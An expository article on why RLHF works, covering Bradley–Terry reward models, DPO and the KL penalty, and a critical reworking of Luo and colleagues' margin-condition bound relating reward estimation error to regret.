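# Why RLHF works: the quality of preference data and the choice of estimator

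## How does RLHF turn human comparisons into a trained model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, most people can pick the more helpful of two answers, though few could define helpfulness precisely. Paul Christiano and colleagues gave the technique its modern form in 2017, when they trained agents to play Atari games using human comparisons of short clips of play. Other researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and OpenAI then used it for InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

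RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work that follows a language model's initial training on web text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside two other parts. In instruction tuning, the model imitates example answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers domains such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. RLHF handles style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

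Why RLHF works so well is still debated. The human judgements may be clear enough that almost any sensible method would learn from them, or the success may come from the particular method used. Weighing these explanations requires some knowledge of how RLHF uses the judgements to change a model.

### From a judge's choice to a reward model

An instruction-tuned language model writes two responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Response A explains in three sentences that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. Response B gives the same explanation inside a page on the history of optics. A judge reads both and chooses A. This adds one row to the dataset, containing the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected response $y_l$ (for "loser"), but not how much better A was or why.

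For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected such rows from about 40 contractors. To speed things up, each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. (Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs together.)

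Learning from the rows takes an assumption about how choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, the true reward $r^*(x,y)$, and makes the chance that A beats B depend on the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,A)}}{e^{r^*(x,A)} + e^{r^*(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,A) - r^*(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

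The left-hand side is the winning probability, the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers A to B. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap, so adding ten to both changes nothing. If A has a true reward of 0.5 and B has one of −0.5, the gap is 1 and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+0.368) \approx 0.73$, so about 73 judges in 100 would choose A.

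| Reward gap | Winning probability | Chance that two random judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The unit of reward is arbitrary until we set a noise level for the judges. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) write the same model with the reward gap divided by a noise scale. With a gap of 1 and a scale of 1, a judge prefers the higher-reward response with probability 0.73, and doubling the scale lowers that to 0.62. A preference can therefore be clear because the responses differ a lot or because the judges are consistent, and under this model we cannot tell which from the comparisons alone.

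The 27 judges who would choose B need not be choosing at random. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out one reading, in which each judge evaluates a response as its true reward plus a personal bias, then picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between a judge's two biases follows a logistic distribution across the population, the Bradley–Terry formula follows. A standard normal distribution leads instead to the older Thurstone model, under which a reward gap of 1 gives a 0.84 probability of choosing A.

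A reward model is a function $r_\phi(x,y)$ that approximates the true reward. In practice it is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Maximum likelihood means choosing $\phi$ so that the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

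where $D$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over its rows. Before training, the reward model might score A and B equally, and the loss on the row is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Training then pushes A's score up and B's down. If the same pair went to a great many judges, the average loss would bottom out at 0.58, exactly where the fitted gap equals 1. A fitted gap of 3 would cost 0.86, because it makes the 27% of rows in which B won look very improbable. So the loss can recover the size of a gap from nothing but yes-or-no choices.

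Preference datasets rarely send a pair to many judges, though. In a typical one, each response is compared once, with one other response. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. The loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the fitted reward gap grows, so only other comparisons can limit the gap, through features that responses share, such as brevity or a correct mechanism. The function class of $r_\phi$ therefore matters as well as the loss.

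### From a reward model to a policy

The language model under training is a policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: for each prompt $x$ it assigns a probability to every response $y$, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same model before preference training. RLHF looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

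The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses, and the second is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from the policy. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model seldom gives. $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in its answers.

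This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

with $Z(x)$ the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Pretend that A and B are the only possible responses, that the reference model gives A only 20% of the time, and that the reward model has learned the correct gap of 1. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives A 40% of the time, so it still mostly produces the worse answer. With $\beta = 0.5$ the share is 65%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is above 99.9%.

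A real language model has far too many possible responses to compute $Z(x)$, so the two-stage method approaches the solution by trial and error. The classic algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Roughly, the policy generates a new response, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty from the score. PPO then makes the response more likely if the resulting score is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower, while limiting how far each update can go. A separate network, the critic, estimates the expected score. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) lists several newer algorithms, including RLOO and GRPO, that omit the critic to save computation.

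Rafailov and colleagues found a way around this loop. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), runs the exact solution backwards and expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on gaps between responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. What remains is then a loss on the policy itself:

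$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The sky example confirms the algebra. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy gives A and B probabilities of 65% and 35%, compared with 20% and 80% in the reference model. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then $0.5 \times (\log 3.24 - \log 0.44) \approx 1$, which matches the reward gap. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO counts as a direct method because it needs no separate reward model or fresh responses.

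### How far the result can fall short

A fitted reward can have errors that do no harm. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) distinguish estimation error from regret. Estimation error is the squared distance between the fitted and the true reward, summed over the responses to a prompt and averaged over prompts. They shift rewards to sum to zero on each prompt, since comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Regret is the true reward lost by choosing responses by the fitted reward instead of the true one.

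In the example, the true rewards are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A reward model that outputs 2 and −2 has an estimation error of 4.5 but zero regret, because it still ranks A first. A reward model that outputs −0.1 and 0.1 has an estimation error of only 0.72, but it ranks B first, so its regret is 1, the full gap between the true rewards. Luo and colleagues define regret this way, for a rule that always gives the top-scoring response. Under a KL penalty, the size of the fitted gap also matters. With $\beta = 0.5$, the inflated gap of 4 would raise A's share from 65% to above 99%. Inflating the gap does no damage on prompts where the ranking is right, but it does a good deal of damage where the ranking is wrong.

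A convergence rate describes how fast such errors shrink with more data, typically by guaranteeing that the error is at most $C\,N^{-k}$ after $N$ comparisons. A smaller constant $C$ reduces the data needed to reach a given bound by a fixed proportion, while a larger exponent $k$ saves a greater proportion as the target bound gets smaller. Halving the bound takes $2^{1/k}$ times as many comparisons, which is four times as many if $k = 1/2$ and 64 times as many if $k = 1/6$. These guarantees cover the worst case that the assumptions allow, and actual training can do better.

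No such guarantee holds if the comparisons are of the wrong responses. Coverage is the extent to which the compared responses represent those the trained policy will produce. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) measure it by the largest ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the source of the data. For response A, that ratio is 65% to 20%, a little over 3. For a response that the reference model gives once in a million times and the trained policy gives half the time, the ratio is 500,000, and hardly any comparisons include that response. Global coverage limits this ratio for every possible policy, while local coverage limits it only for policies within a set KL divergence of the reference model. Luo and colleagues use a related condition, that no response may be nearly absent from the comparisons. This condition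 depends on which responses were compared with each other, not on the policy.

Optimising a policy too far against an imperfect reward model can cause overoptimisation, in which the fitted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the true reward at any point. They then trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against those. The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. When they generated $n$ responses and kept the top-scoring one, the gold score followed $d(a - b\,d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, so it peaked at $d = a/2b$.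 More comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance.

Aouad and colleagues have since derived an upper bound on the gain in true reward over the reference model that holds for any estimator. Their model treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$, the gain cannot exceed roughly $s\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log M\}}$, leaving out a factor for how far comparisons carry over between prompts. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the data term, $s\sqrt{2\log M}$, by only about a fifth. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, fit the predicted shape closely. The bound is the same for noiseless and Bradley–Terry labels.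 Estimators can still fall short of it by different amounts.

### What "preference quality" and "estimator" can mean

People who credit the data usually speak of its quality, and the word covers at least four things.

A preference is clear when the winning probability across the population of judges is far from 1/2. The sky example is middling, with a winning probability of 0.73. More careful judging would not make it clearer, because 27% of judges really do prefer the longer answer, so only a different pair of answers or a different population could.

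A recorded label is accurate if it matches the ordering by true reward, and label noise is any recorded preference that contradicts that ordering. If response A has the higher true reward, a judge who prefers A but clicks B by mistake adds noise. Under this definition, so does a judge who sincerely prefers B, and the two labels look identical in the data. Checking the judges' work removes the mistakes but leaves the sincere disagreements.

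Agreement is how often two judges make the same choice. At a gap of 1 it is 61%, as shown in the last column of the table. Ouyang and colleagues measured about 73% among the people who labelled InstructGPT's data. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because judges who share a weakness for confident prose can agree on a confident error. Disagreement is not always noise around one fixed preference, although the standard estimator treats it that way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers another explanation, that labels shift with the rater's state, and points out that the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the responses, the label and often a timestamp. These fields provide little evidence for telling the two explanations apart.

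The fourth sense concerns whether the responses in the pairs are good and varied. This can conflict with clarity. When an excellent answer is paired with a terrible one, the preference is very clear, but the model learns little about what separates excellent from good. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats the quality of the preferences and the quality of the responses separately in its experiments.

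Authors easily switch between these senses. Luo and colleagues test their theory by replacing the winning probabilities of up to 80% of the training samples with values drawn from between 0.4 and 0.6. They call this label noise, but it changes how clear the preferences are. The survey by Liu and colleagues separates the senses more clearly, dividing data quality into heterogeneity among annotators, distinguishability of the two responses, and noise.

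"Estimator" also has several meanings. In the narrow statistical sense, it is the loss and the class of functions used to fit the reward model. Sun and colleagues address this choice when they argue that a reward model need only rank responses correctly, so an ordinary binary classifier could replace the Bradley–Terry loss. A broader sense includes the choice between a two-stage and a direct method, which also determines whether the policy trains on its own fresh responses or on a fixed set of pairs. People use the term more broadly still for the algorithm that optimises the policy, such as PPO or GRPO, though changing that algorithm does not change the reward model.

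Luo and colleagues argue for the importance of data quality. They prove that regret falls with a better exponent under a margin condition, meaning that few prompts have a best response that barely beats an alternative. They call this improvement "independent of the specific estimators used". In their theorem, quality means clear preferences in the population, and the estimator is whatever produced the fitted reward. The policy takes the top-scoring response, so the setup involves no KL penalty or policy-optimisation algorithm.

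The choice of estimator matters when no single reward describes everyone's preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives an example in which 70% of people prefer option 1 to its alternative by a utility gap of 1, while 30% prefer the alternative by a gap of 3. Average utility favours the alternative, since $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$. But option 1 wins about 53% of comparisons, so the standard loss ranks it first, and would do so however strongly the minority felt. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind and fitting them in the same way would not help. Methods also differ in the data coverage they need. Song and colleagues prove that direct methods need global coverage to reach the best policy, while local coverage is enough for the two-stage method.

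The dispute is thus over how broadly to read the theorem. On a narrow reading, a given estimation error causes less regret when preferences are clear, whatever method produced the error. On a broad reading, RLHF works because preferences are clear, and the choice of estimator hardly matters. The narrow claim could be true even if estimators differ in how much error they leave, which reward they converge on, and how the policy then uses that reward.

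## What has been proved about clear preferences?

Luo and colleagues' theory has two parts. The first is an inequality that converts estimation error into regret, and this is where clear preferences help. The second is a guarantee on the estimation error for one estimator, a deep neural network trained by maximum likelihood. The phrase "independent of the specific estimators used" applies only to the first part.

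### The margin condition

Let $y^*$ be the response to a prompt $x$ with the highest true reward, and let $y'$ be any other response. The margin condition is that, for every $t$ between 0 and 1/2,

$$\Pr_x\Big[\,P(y^* \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 \le t\,\Big] \;\le\; c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

The left-hand side is the share of prompts on which the best response beats the alternative with probability at most $1/2 + t$. On the right, $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the margin parameter. When $\alpha = 0$, the exponent is zero and the condition rules nothing out. As $\alpha$ rises towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, so near-ties must become extremely rare.

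Luo and colleagues give an example with two responses per prompt, where the better one's winning probability is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1. A share $2t$ of prompts then lies within $t$ of 1/2, so 20% of prompts have a winning probability below 0.6 and 2% have one below 0.51. This gives $c = 2$, a power of 1, and $\alpha = 1/2$. If near-ties were rarer, with the share proportional to $t^2$, $\alpha$ would be 2/3, and if they were more common, with the share proportional to $\sqrt{t}$, it would be 1/3.

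A larger $\alpha$ is supposed to indicate clearer preferences, but only in the sense that the share of prompts shrinks faster as we approach an exact tie. It does not measure average clarity. Winning probabilities spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.52 also give $\alpha = 1/2$, although almost every prompt is then close to a coin toss. The difference shows up in the constant, which rises from 2 to 50.

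The condition concerns only comparisons that involve the best response, so it can hold even when judges are split over which of two mediocre answers is better. It also rules out ties for first place. If 5% of prompts had two equally good best responses, the left-hand side would never drop below 5%, and no $\alpha$ above zero would satisfy the condition. This restriction matters for open-ended writing, where one can often reword the best answer without making it worse.

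The proof uses reward gaps, so the condition on winning probabilities has to be converted into a condition on those gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of $t$ gives a winning probability of at most $1/2 + t/4$, because the logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. Every prompt with a gap below $t$ therefore has a winning probability below $1/2 + t/4$, so the share of prompts with a gap below $t$ is at most $c\,(t/4)^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. In the evenly spread example, this bound is 50% for gaps below 1, and the exact share is 46%. The Thurstone model has a slope of about 0.40 at zero, which changes the constant but not the exponent.

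### From estimation error to regret

For any fitted reward $r$, let $\mathrm{Err}(r)$ be its estimation error and $\mathrm{Reg}(r)$ the regret of the policy that always gives the response $r$ scores highest. The proof splits the prompts into near-ties, where the reward gap is at most a threshold $\tau$, and clear cases, where it is larger. Mistakes on near-ties add little regret, while mistakes on clear cases require $r$ to be badly wrong.

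On a small-gap prompt, choosing the runner-up lowers the reward by at most $\tau$. The margin condition limits the share of these prompts to $c'\tau^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$, where $c'$ is the constant after converting to reward gaps. Multiplying the two bounds, small-gap prompts add at most $c'\tau^{1/(1-\alpha)}$ to the regret.

(As written, this step holds only for two responses. With three or more, the policy might skip the runner-up and choose something far worse. The repair is to split prompts by the reward actually lost. A loss between zero and $\tau$ can occur only where the gap is at most $\tau$, so the same limit applies and the exponent survives.)

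Suppose the policy chooses B on a prompt where A is better by more than $\tau$. The fitted reward must score B at least as high as A, so it underrates A, overrates B, or both, and these errors add up to more than $\tau$. In the sky example, the reward model that ranked B first was wrong by 0.6 on each response, a total of 1.2, which was enough to overturn a gap of 1.

Errors that large cannot be common if the average error is small. Markov's inequality makes this exact: a non-negative quantity with average $m$ can reach $k$ on at most a share $m/k$ of prompts. Two errors that add up to more than $\tau$ have squares that add up to at least $\tau^2/2$, so costly mistakes affect at most a share $2\,\mathrm{Err}(r)/\tau^2$ of prompts. Each costs at most $B$, the largest difference between two true rewards. (Luo and colleagues add up the errors on all responses, which puts the number of responses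 where the 2 stands here.) Altogether,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(r) \;\le\; c'\,\tau^{1/(1-\alpha)} \;+\; \frac{2B\,\mathrm{Err}(r)}{\tau^2}$$

The threshold is ours to choose. Lowering it shrinks the first term and inflates the second, and the two balance when $\tau$ is proportional to $\mathrm{Err}(r)^{(1-\alpha)/(3-2\alpha)}$. Substituting this value gives the theorem, for some constant $C$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(r) \;\le\; C\,\mathrm{Err}(r)^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$$

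Without the margin condition, every prompt might be a near-tie, so the first term is $\tau$ and the same balancing gives an exponent of 1/3.

| Margin parameter $\alpha$ | Power of $t$ in the margin condition | Exponent in the regret bound | Fall in the regret bound when estimation error falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 4.6-fold |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| 3/4 | 3 | 2/3 | 22-fold |
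| 0.9 | 9 | 5/6 | 46-fold |
| approaching 1 | unlimited | approaching 1 | approaching 100-fold |

The bottom row is easiest to understand when every prompt has a reward gap larger than some fixed $h$. Set $\tau = h$, and there are no small-gap prompts left. Only the second term remains, $2B\,\mathrm{Err}(r)/h^2$, which is proportional to the estimation error. Luo and colleagues call this end of the scale noiseless, but judges may still disagree on every prompt, provided that the majority is never too thin. (A tighter argument improves the exponents in all the other rows, and so narrows the advantage of clear preferences.)

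A companion result bounds how often the policy picks the wrong response, regardless of how much reward each mistake loses. The share of wrong choices is at most a constant times $\mathrm{Err}(r)^{\alpha/(3-2\alpha)}$. For $\alpha = 1/2$ the exponent is 1/4, so reducing the estimation error 100-fold reduces the bound only about threefold. With $\alpha = 0$ the exponent is zero and there is no guarantee, since a policy facing only near-ties could choose wrongly half the time and still lose very little reward.

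The argument does not depend on how $r$ was obtained, whether from a neural network, a linear model or a guess. The split into small and large gaps uses only the true reward, and Markov's inequality uses only the average squared error. So for a given estimation error, clear preferences give a smaller bound on regret, whichever estimator is used. The argument does not bound the estimation error itself.

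### A guarantee for neural networks

The second half of the theory deals with that error. Luo and colleagues consider a fully connected network with ReLU units, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Their guarantee depends on assumptions about the reward, the responses and the pattern of comparisons.

The true reward must be bounded and must vary smoothly with the prompt, which they represent as $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. A parameter $\beta$ measures the smoothness, and is roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. (Boundedness strictly excludes the evenly spread example, since winning probabilities close to 1 require unlimited reward gaps. Capping the probabilities at 0.99, where the gap is 4.6, solves this without changing $\alpha$.)

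The set of responses must also be finite and the same for every prompt. This fits a recommender system that picks from a fixed list well, but it fits a chatbot less well, because a chatbot writes new responses to each prompt, and "response 3" to one question has nothing to do with "response 3" to another.

Two kinds of error then pull in opposite directions. A small network may be unable to reproduce the true reward, while a large one can fit the accidents of a finite sample. The best balance in the proof comes from a network whose width does not depend on the number of comparisons $N$ and whose depth grows slightly more slowly than $\sqrt{N}$. Up to logarithmic factors, the estimation error is then at most of order $N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$. Feeding this into the first half of the theory gives

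$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat r) \;\lesssim\; N^{-\frac{\beta}{(d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha)}}$$

where $\hat r$ is the fitted network and the sign $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithms.

With ten input dimensions and $\beta = 2$, the exponent is 1/21 without the margin condition, so halving the bound takes about two million times as many comparisons. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the exponent is 1/14 and the factor falls to about 16,000. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the exponent approaches 1/7 and the factor approaches 128. Clear preferences therefore greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed to shrink the bound. But all three factors are far too high to describe real training, because the worst case includes reward functions much more irregular than human preferences are likely to be.

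The prescribed network is also unrealistically large. For the same $d$ and $\beta$ and 10,000 comparisons, the formulas give a width of about a million units and a depth of about 40,000 layers. Luo and colleagues offer these formulas as guidance for practitioners, but in their simulations a broad range of far smaller networks came close to the lowest regret.

The last assumption, about the pattern of comparisons, is the most useful in practice. Maximum likelihood finds a reward function that explains the recorded choices, and the proof has to infer from this that the rewards themselves are accurate. The inference depends partly on how sharply the likelihood responds to a change in the reward gap, and partly on which responses the judges compared. Picture each response as a point, and link two points if judges have compared them. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $i$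 and $j$, and $w_i$ is the error in the fitted reward of response $i$, the connectivity of this graph is

$$\lambda_2 = \min_{w_1+w_2+\dots=0}\; \frac{\sum_{i<j} \frac{n_{ij}}{N}\,(w_i - w_j)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The numerator measures the part of the error that shows up in the comparisons, and the denominator measures the total error. If $\lambda_2$ is tiny, some pattern of errors barely shows up in the data. The bound on the estimation error contains the factor $1/\lambda_2$.

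For example, suppose judges make 500 comparisons between responses 1 and 2, 500 between responses 2 and 3, and only one between responses 3 and 4. Suppose also that the fitted rewards are too high by 1 for the first three responses and too low by 3 for the fourth. The gaps among the first three are then correct, but the gap between responses 3 and 4 is off by 4, and only one of the 1,001 comparisons tests it. The average squared error over the comparisons is about 0.016, while the total squared error in the rewards is 12, about 750 times larger.

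Collecting more data in the same pattern does not help, because $1/\lambda_2$ grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. (It is about three-quarters of that number. Luo and colleagues give one and a half times that number, which is also proportional growth.) If response 4 is the best answer, the policy may never choose it, however clearly the judges prefer it, because they have rarely been asked to compare it with other responses. This can happen even though the reward model predicts the judges' choices almost perfectly.

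Good comparison designs are easy to find. With ten responses, $1/\lambda_2$ is 4.5 if judges compare every pair equally often, and 9 if they compare everything with one fixed baseline. If they compare each response only with its neighbours in a chain, it is about 92. The penalty grows with the cube of the number of responses for a chain, but only linearly for the other two designs. Rankings like those collected for InstructGPT do well by this standard because a ranking covers every pair.

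### Where the margin condition comes from

The condition predates RLHF and comes from the theory of binary classification, where the task is to predict a label of 0 or 1 from features $x$. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the label is 1. The best rule predicts 1 whenever $p(x)$ exceeds 1/2, and the excess error of any other rule is its error rate minus that of the best rule. When $p(x)$ is near 1/2, it is hard to tell which label is more likely, but choosing the less likely one adds little excess error. The same is true of prompts with a small reward gap, where the better response is hard to identify but choosing the worse one loses little reward.

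Earlier guarantees on excess error typically shrank no faster than $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples. *Smooth Discrimination Analysis* (Mammen and Tsybakov, 1999) showed that faster rates are possible when deciding which of two populations an observation came from, provided the populations' densities are nearly equal only in a small region. *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning* (Tsybakov, 2004) restated this assumption for classification. If $p(x)$ is the probability that $x$ has the first of two labels, the assumption is that the probability of $p(x)$ lying within $t$ of 1/2 is at most a constant times a power of $t$. The cases range from the most favourable, where $p(x)$ jumps at the boundary between the two labels, to the least favourable, where it stays almost flat near 1/2. The 2004 paper also constructed a classifier that achieves the faster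 rates without requiring advance knowledge of how favourable the case is.

A stricter version, named after Pascal Massart, requires $p(x)$ to stay at least a fixed distance from 1/2 everywhere. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, showed how much this condition improves the bound on excess error. Suppose the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.6, and we use 100,000 examples to choose from a class of rules with VC dimension 10 (a standard measure of complexity). Leaving out constants, their bound is 0.0035, compared with 0.01 if $p(x)$ can come arbitrarily close to 1/2. Their lower bounds show that no method can do much better across all such problems.

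These results concern methods that search directly for the rule with the fewest mistakes on the data. A reward model instead estimates a function first and then acts on the estimate, which statisticians call a plug-in rule. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) proved in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* that, under the margin condition, some plug-in rules achieve rates faster than $n^{-1/2}$, and in favourable cases faster than $n^{-1}$. Mammen and Tsybakov had earlier concluded that fast rates could not be guaranteed for plug-in rules, and others took this as a sign that such rules were inferior.

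Audibert and Tsybakov's paper is the closest precursor of the RLHF theorem, and it uses the same split between points near the boundary and points far from it. They write the power of $t$ in their condition as $\alpha$, while the RLHF version writes it as $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Yan points out in a set of lecture notes, *Chapter 6 Fast rate under margin condition*, that both conventions are common. Another small difference is that Audibert and Tsybakov exclude exact ties, since neither label is then a mistake, whereas the RLHF version counts them.

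The more important difference is what they require of the estimator. In their argument, the chance that the estimate of $p(x)$ is off by more than $\delta$ at a given point must fall exponentially as $\delta^2$ grows. The fast rates depend on this property, which not every estimator has. Luo and colleagues instead use Markov's inequality, which needs only the average squared error. Their theorem therefore covers any reward function, but with a weaker exponent.

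### How Luo and colleagues interpret the result

Luo and colleagues argue that RLHF performs well with relatively few comparisons because human preferences are rich in information as long as they are unambiguous. They see the sharper regret bound as theoretical support for this and cite the InstructGPT data as an example of high consensus. The practical advice that follows is to curate preference data carefully and perhaps to filter out ambiguous pairs.

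The paper credits the data only with improving the exponent from 1/3 to $1/(3-2\alpha)$, and it is correct to do so. It does not claim that all estimators are equally good. Much of it is about how a network's size affects its error, though it does not address the difficulty of training one. The larger suggestion, that clear human beliefs help explain the success of RLHF, also requires that people's actual preferences satisfy the condition with a reasonably large $\alpha$.

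Luo and colleagues consider this premise checkable, which they count as an advantage over earlier work that placed conditions directly on the unobserved reward. Winning probabilities can be estimated by showing the same pair to many judges, but $\alpha$ depends on what happens very close to 1/2, where many more judgements are needed. Distinguishing a winning probability of 0.51 from one of 0.50 takes roughly 10,000 judgements of a single pair, and most preference datasets contain only one judgement per pair. They test their theory on simulated preferences and do not estimate $\alpha$ for any real dataset.

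## Does the proof show that the estimator does not matter?

It does not. Luo and colleagues prove a bound on regret that holds for any fitted reward, but the bound depends on the reward's estimation error, which can differ greatly between two estimators trained on the same comparisons. Only the exponent is the same for both, because it depends on how rare near-ties are in people's preferences.

Suppose a better estimator cuts the estimation error from 0.01 to 0.0001. Leaving out constants, the regret bound falls from 0.1 to 0.01 at an exponent of 1/2, and from 0.01 to 0.0001 at an exponent of 1. With clear preferences, a better estimator therefore reduces the bound by a larger factor, 100 instead of 10. The absolute reduction is smaller, about 0.01 instead of 0.09, because the bound was already lower. Someone who can tolerate a regret of 0.01 might reasonably stop caring about the estimator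 at that point, but the theorem does not determine how much regret is tolerable.

### How much do clear preferences add?

Luo and colleagues compare their exponent, $1/(3-2\alpha)$, with the 1/3 that they obtain without a margin condition. That baseline is too low. The derivation below is ours and uses only their definitions.

Take a prompt on which the fitted reward $r$ picks $\hat y$ while the best response is $y^*$, and write $e(y)$ for the error $r(y) - r^*(y)$. Since $r$ scores $\hat y$ at least as high as $y^*$, the lost reward cannot exceed the two errors combined:

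$$r^*(y^*) - r^*(\hat y) \;\le\; |e(y^*)| + |e(\hat y)|$$

The square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares. So the squared regret on a prompt is at most twice the total squared error on that prompt. An average is never larger than the square root of the average square, which gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(r) \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Err}(r)}$$

This bound has an exponent of 1/2. It requires no margin condition or limit on the size of the rewards, and it does not get worse as the number of responses grows. In the sky example, the reward model that ranked B first had an estimation error of 0.72, which gives a bound of 1.2 on the regret. The actual regret was 1.

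No better exponent is possible without a further condition. Suppose every prompt has two responses with a reward gap of $g$, the fitted reward scores them equally, and the tie is broken in favor of the worse response. The estimation error is then $g^2/2$ and the regret is $g$, which equals the bound no matter how small $g$ is.

The published proof gives a loose bound because it treats every serious mistake as losing $B$, the largest possible loss. Losing $B$ on a prompt requires errors that add up to $B$, which are much rarer than errors just large enough to overturn a gap of $\tau$.

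The same idea sharpens the bound when the margin condition holds. This time, split the prompts by the regret on each one, and ignore those with none. If the regret is between zero and $\tau$, the policy missed the best response and lost at least the gap to the runner-up, so that gap is at most $\tau$. The margin condition limits the share of such prompts to $c'\tau^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. If the regret is above $\tau$, it is at most its own square divided by $\tau$, and hence at most twice the squared error on the prompt divided by $\tau$. Together,

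$$\mathrm{Reg}(r) \;\le\; c'\,\tau^{1/(1-\alpha)} + \frac{2\,\mathrm{Err}(r)}{\tau}$$

where the published version has $2B\,\mathrm{Err}(r)/\tau^2$ as its second term. The two terms balance when $\tau$ is proportional to $\mathrm{Err}(r)^{(1-\alpha)/(2-\alpha)}$, and the result is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(r) \;\le\; C\,\mathrm{Err}(r)^{1/(2-\alpha)}$$

If every prompt has a gap of at least $h$, the regret on each prompt is either zero or at least $h$. Setting $\tau = h$ removes the first term and leaves $2\,\mathrm{Err}(r)/h$.

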